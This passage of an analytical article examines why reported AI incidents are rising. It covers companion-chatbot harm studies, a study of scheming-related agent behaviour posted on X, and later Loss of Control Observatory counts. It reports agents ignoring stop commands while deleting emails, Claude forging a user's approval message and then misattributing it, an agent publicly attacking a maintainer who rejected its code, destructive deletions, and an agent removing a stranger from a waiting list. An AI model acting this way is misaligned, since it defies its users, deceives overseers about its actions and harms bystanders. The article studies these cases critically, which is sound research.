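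The second study identified six types of harm, including verbal abuse, self-inflicted harm and privacy violations, in more than 35,000 conversation excerpts shared by an online community of people who use Replika, a companion app. People post their most striking conversations, so the excerpts can't show how common these harms are among Replika users. They do suggest that the databases mainly record extreme cases, such as suicides and lawsuits. Less visible harms, such as a user slowly withdrawing from her friends, are unlikely to appear in the news.

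Neither study measured change over time. The increase in chatbot incidents could reflect longer and more intimate conversations, a larger number of vulnerable users, or journalists and families learning from lawsuits to ask what a person had been telling a chatbot.

Reports of discrimination fell in 2025 while AI use was growing, which is just as hard to interpret. Applicants can't easily tell when a hiring system discriminates against them, so fewer reports may mean less attention rather than less discrimination.

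### Agents' misbehaviour in users' posts

Most news-based databases often miss incidents in which an AI agent deletes the wrong files or ignores an instruction to stop. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched posts on the social network X for such cases. They work with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Britain's AI Security Institute funded the project.

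The study defines scheming as a system's covert pursuit of goals that its developer or user did not intend. Most of its cases fall into a broader category, "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. In another, Claude wrote itself a message approving the launch of a website, launched the site and then claimed that the user had written the message.

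The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with either scheming or a reaction such as shock. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared conversation, so they could see what the system had written. They used a cheap language model to remove the obviously irrelevant posts. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 score the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt.

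| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

To test the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts. Their agreement, measured by kappa as in MIT's pilot, was 0.70, well above the 0.31 for MIT's reviewers on severity. Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' combined scores. The scale seems reasonably consistent, but the experts saw only the same posts and images as the model and couldn't check what had happened on a user's computer.

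About three-quarters of the incidents (516 of 698) scored exactly 5, the lowest passing score. A score of 5 requires evidence that makes scheming-related behaviour more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence can be partial, concern something minor or raise doubts about credibility. None of the incidents scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

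Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the growth in incidents with the growth in two kinds of online discussion.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

This comparison is the study's best feature. The proportion of screened posts that contained a credible incident nearly tripled, from 0.21% to 0.61%, whereas incidents should have grown about 1.7-fold if people had only been talking more about misbehaving AI. Statistical tests on the daily counts make chance a very unlikely explanation.

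However, the comparison doesn't control for use. During the study period, developers released several models designed for agents, as well as OpenClaw, an open-source tool that lets an agent work with a person's files and accounts. If five times as many people gave agents access to their files between October and March, a fivefold rise in incidents would mean the rate per user hadn't changed. The researchers say they lack the total number of interactions and can't reliably track whether models have become more inclined to scheme.

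Posting habits could also have changed in a way that the number of posts doesn't capture. A complaint that scores low without a clear screenshot can pass with a full transcript, and good evidence became easier to post as more programmers used agents that keep a written record of their actions. The model was told to look for fakes, but any it missed would also be counted.

Deciding what a system was trying to do is even harder. The researchers acknowledge that the worst losses in the study, including the deletion of a company's entire online infrastructure and of a user's whole hard drive, may have happened because an agent misunderstood an instruction. A rise in such mistakes calls for different remedies than a rise in deception.

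Common Dreams went well beyond the findings when it reported that chatbots were scheming against users nearly five times as often as in October. The findings showed a rise in posted incidents, which doesn't establish that the behaviour itself became more common. An expert quoted in the same article raised the more cautious concern that aggressive marketing will lead more people to use AI for riskier tasks. That would increase harm even if the models stayed the same.

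The OECD's monitor recorded the study itself as an incident. A single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers press reports about all of the nearly 700 cases. The AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of them. If its editors began collecting posts from X as the study did, their annual count could more than double even if incidents had not become more common.

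### What happened after March

The Centre has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) calls the July figure a record.

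These figures look less like a steady rise when read alongside the earlier study. The last month of that study already had 319 incidents, about the same as July, so if July set a record, it was probably by a small margin. June must have had about 150 to 170. Unless the observatory changed its method, the monthly count roughly halved between early March and June, then doubled in July.

Growing use can't explain that pattern, because the number of people using agents surely didn't halve in the spring. A faulty product update that a developer later fixed could produce such swings. Public attention could too. The attack on Hugging Face became public in mid-July, and people who had just read about rogue agents may have been quicker to post screenshots of their own agents misbehaving. A monthly breakdown by product would help distinguish these explanations, since a faulty update should affect reports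 about one company's systems, while a burst of attention should affect reports about all of them.

The observatory also found that a growing share of incidents fell into its more serious tiers, especially for deception, according to Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Most incidents still caused little damage. In August, for example, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Australia to make room for its user. Greater attention is a somewhat weaker explanation for the shift towards serious cases, because it should also bring in many trivial complaints. The shift would be consistent with agents becoming more capable, or with users giving them access to more important things.

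### Why are reports rising?

Five explanations are plausible, and none excludes the others.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it as the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| More use | Every measure of adoption has grown | Monthly swings in agent incidents are too large |
| More capable agents | New kinds of incident appeared as agents gained access to files and accounts | Newer models can behave better on the same test |
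| More misuse | Malicious use has grown faster than incidents as a whole | Doesn't apply to agents acting without instructions |
| More attention | Editors see more press scrutiny of AI | Agent incidents outgrew online discussion; incidents didn't gain share in AI news |
| Better detection | Searches of posts and company logs found cases that the press had missed | The AI Incident Database grew by a similar rate in two successive years |

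Wider use is almost certainly one cause of the rise in incidents, and for fraud and generated media, misuse is probably the largest cause. For agents, a mixture of wider use and greater access best explains the evidence. An agent that can only write text can't delete a database, so giving millions of people agents with access to their files creates opportunities for harm that barely existed in 2023. This access would raise the number of incidents per user even if each model became more reliable.

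Greater capability can lower or raise the incident rate. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than the older Mythos 5. But users may stop checking a more reliable agent's work and give it harder tasks, so the improvement on a fixed test may not carry over to everyday use.

Better detection matters most for control incidents inside companies. Many of the cases that companies disclosed in 2026 had happened months earlier, so the disclosure dates don't reliably show when agents began to misbehave.

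Developers could settle much of this with data they already hold. Each month, a company could draw a random sample of, say, 100,000 agent tasks from ordinary use, check them for unauthorised actions with the same software, and publish the results with the total number of tasks. If the share of tasks with unauthorised actions stayed at 0.1% while total tasks tripled, more use would explain the rise in incidents. If the share rose for tasks of the same type and with the same level of access, the agents would be the more likely cause. Media attention couldn't affect either figure. The company could also run its newest checking software on a stored sample from the previous year to separate better detection from worse behaviour.

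Company logs would reveal little about fraud, because criminals often use tools whose developers nobody can identify. Police figures for crime rise when victims become more willing to report, so governments also ask random samples of people about crimes they have experienced, including ones they never reported. Researchers could run a similar survey each year, asking people whether they had lost money to an impersonator and whether the voice or video seemed fake. The survey would miss some cases because victims can't always recognize a fake, but it wouldn't depend on what newspapers chose to cover.
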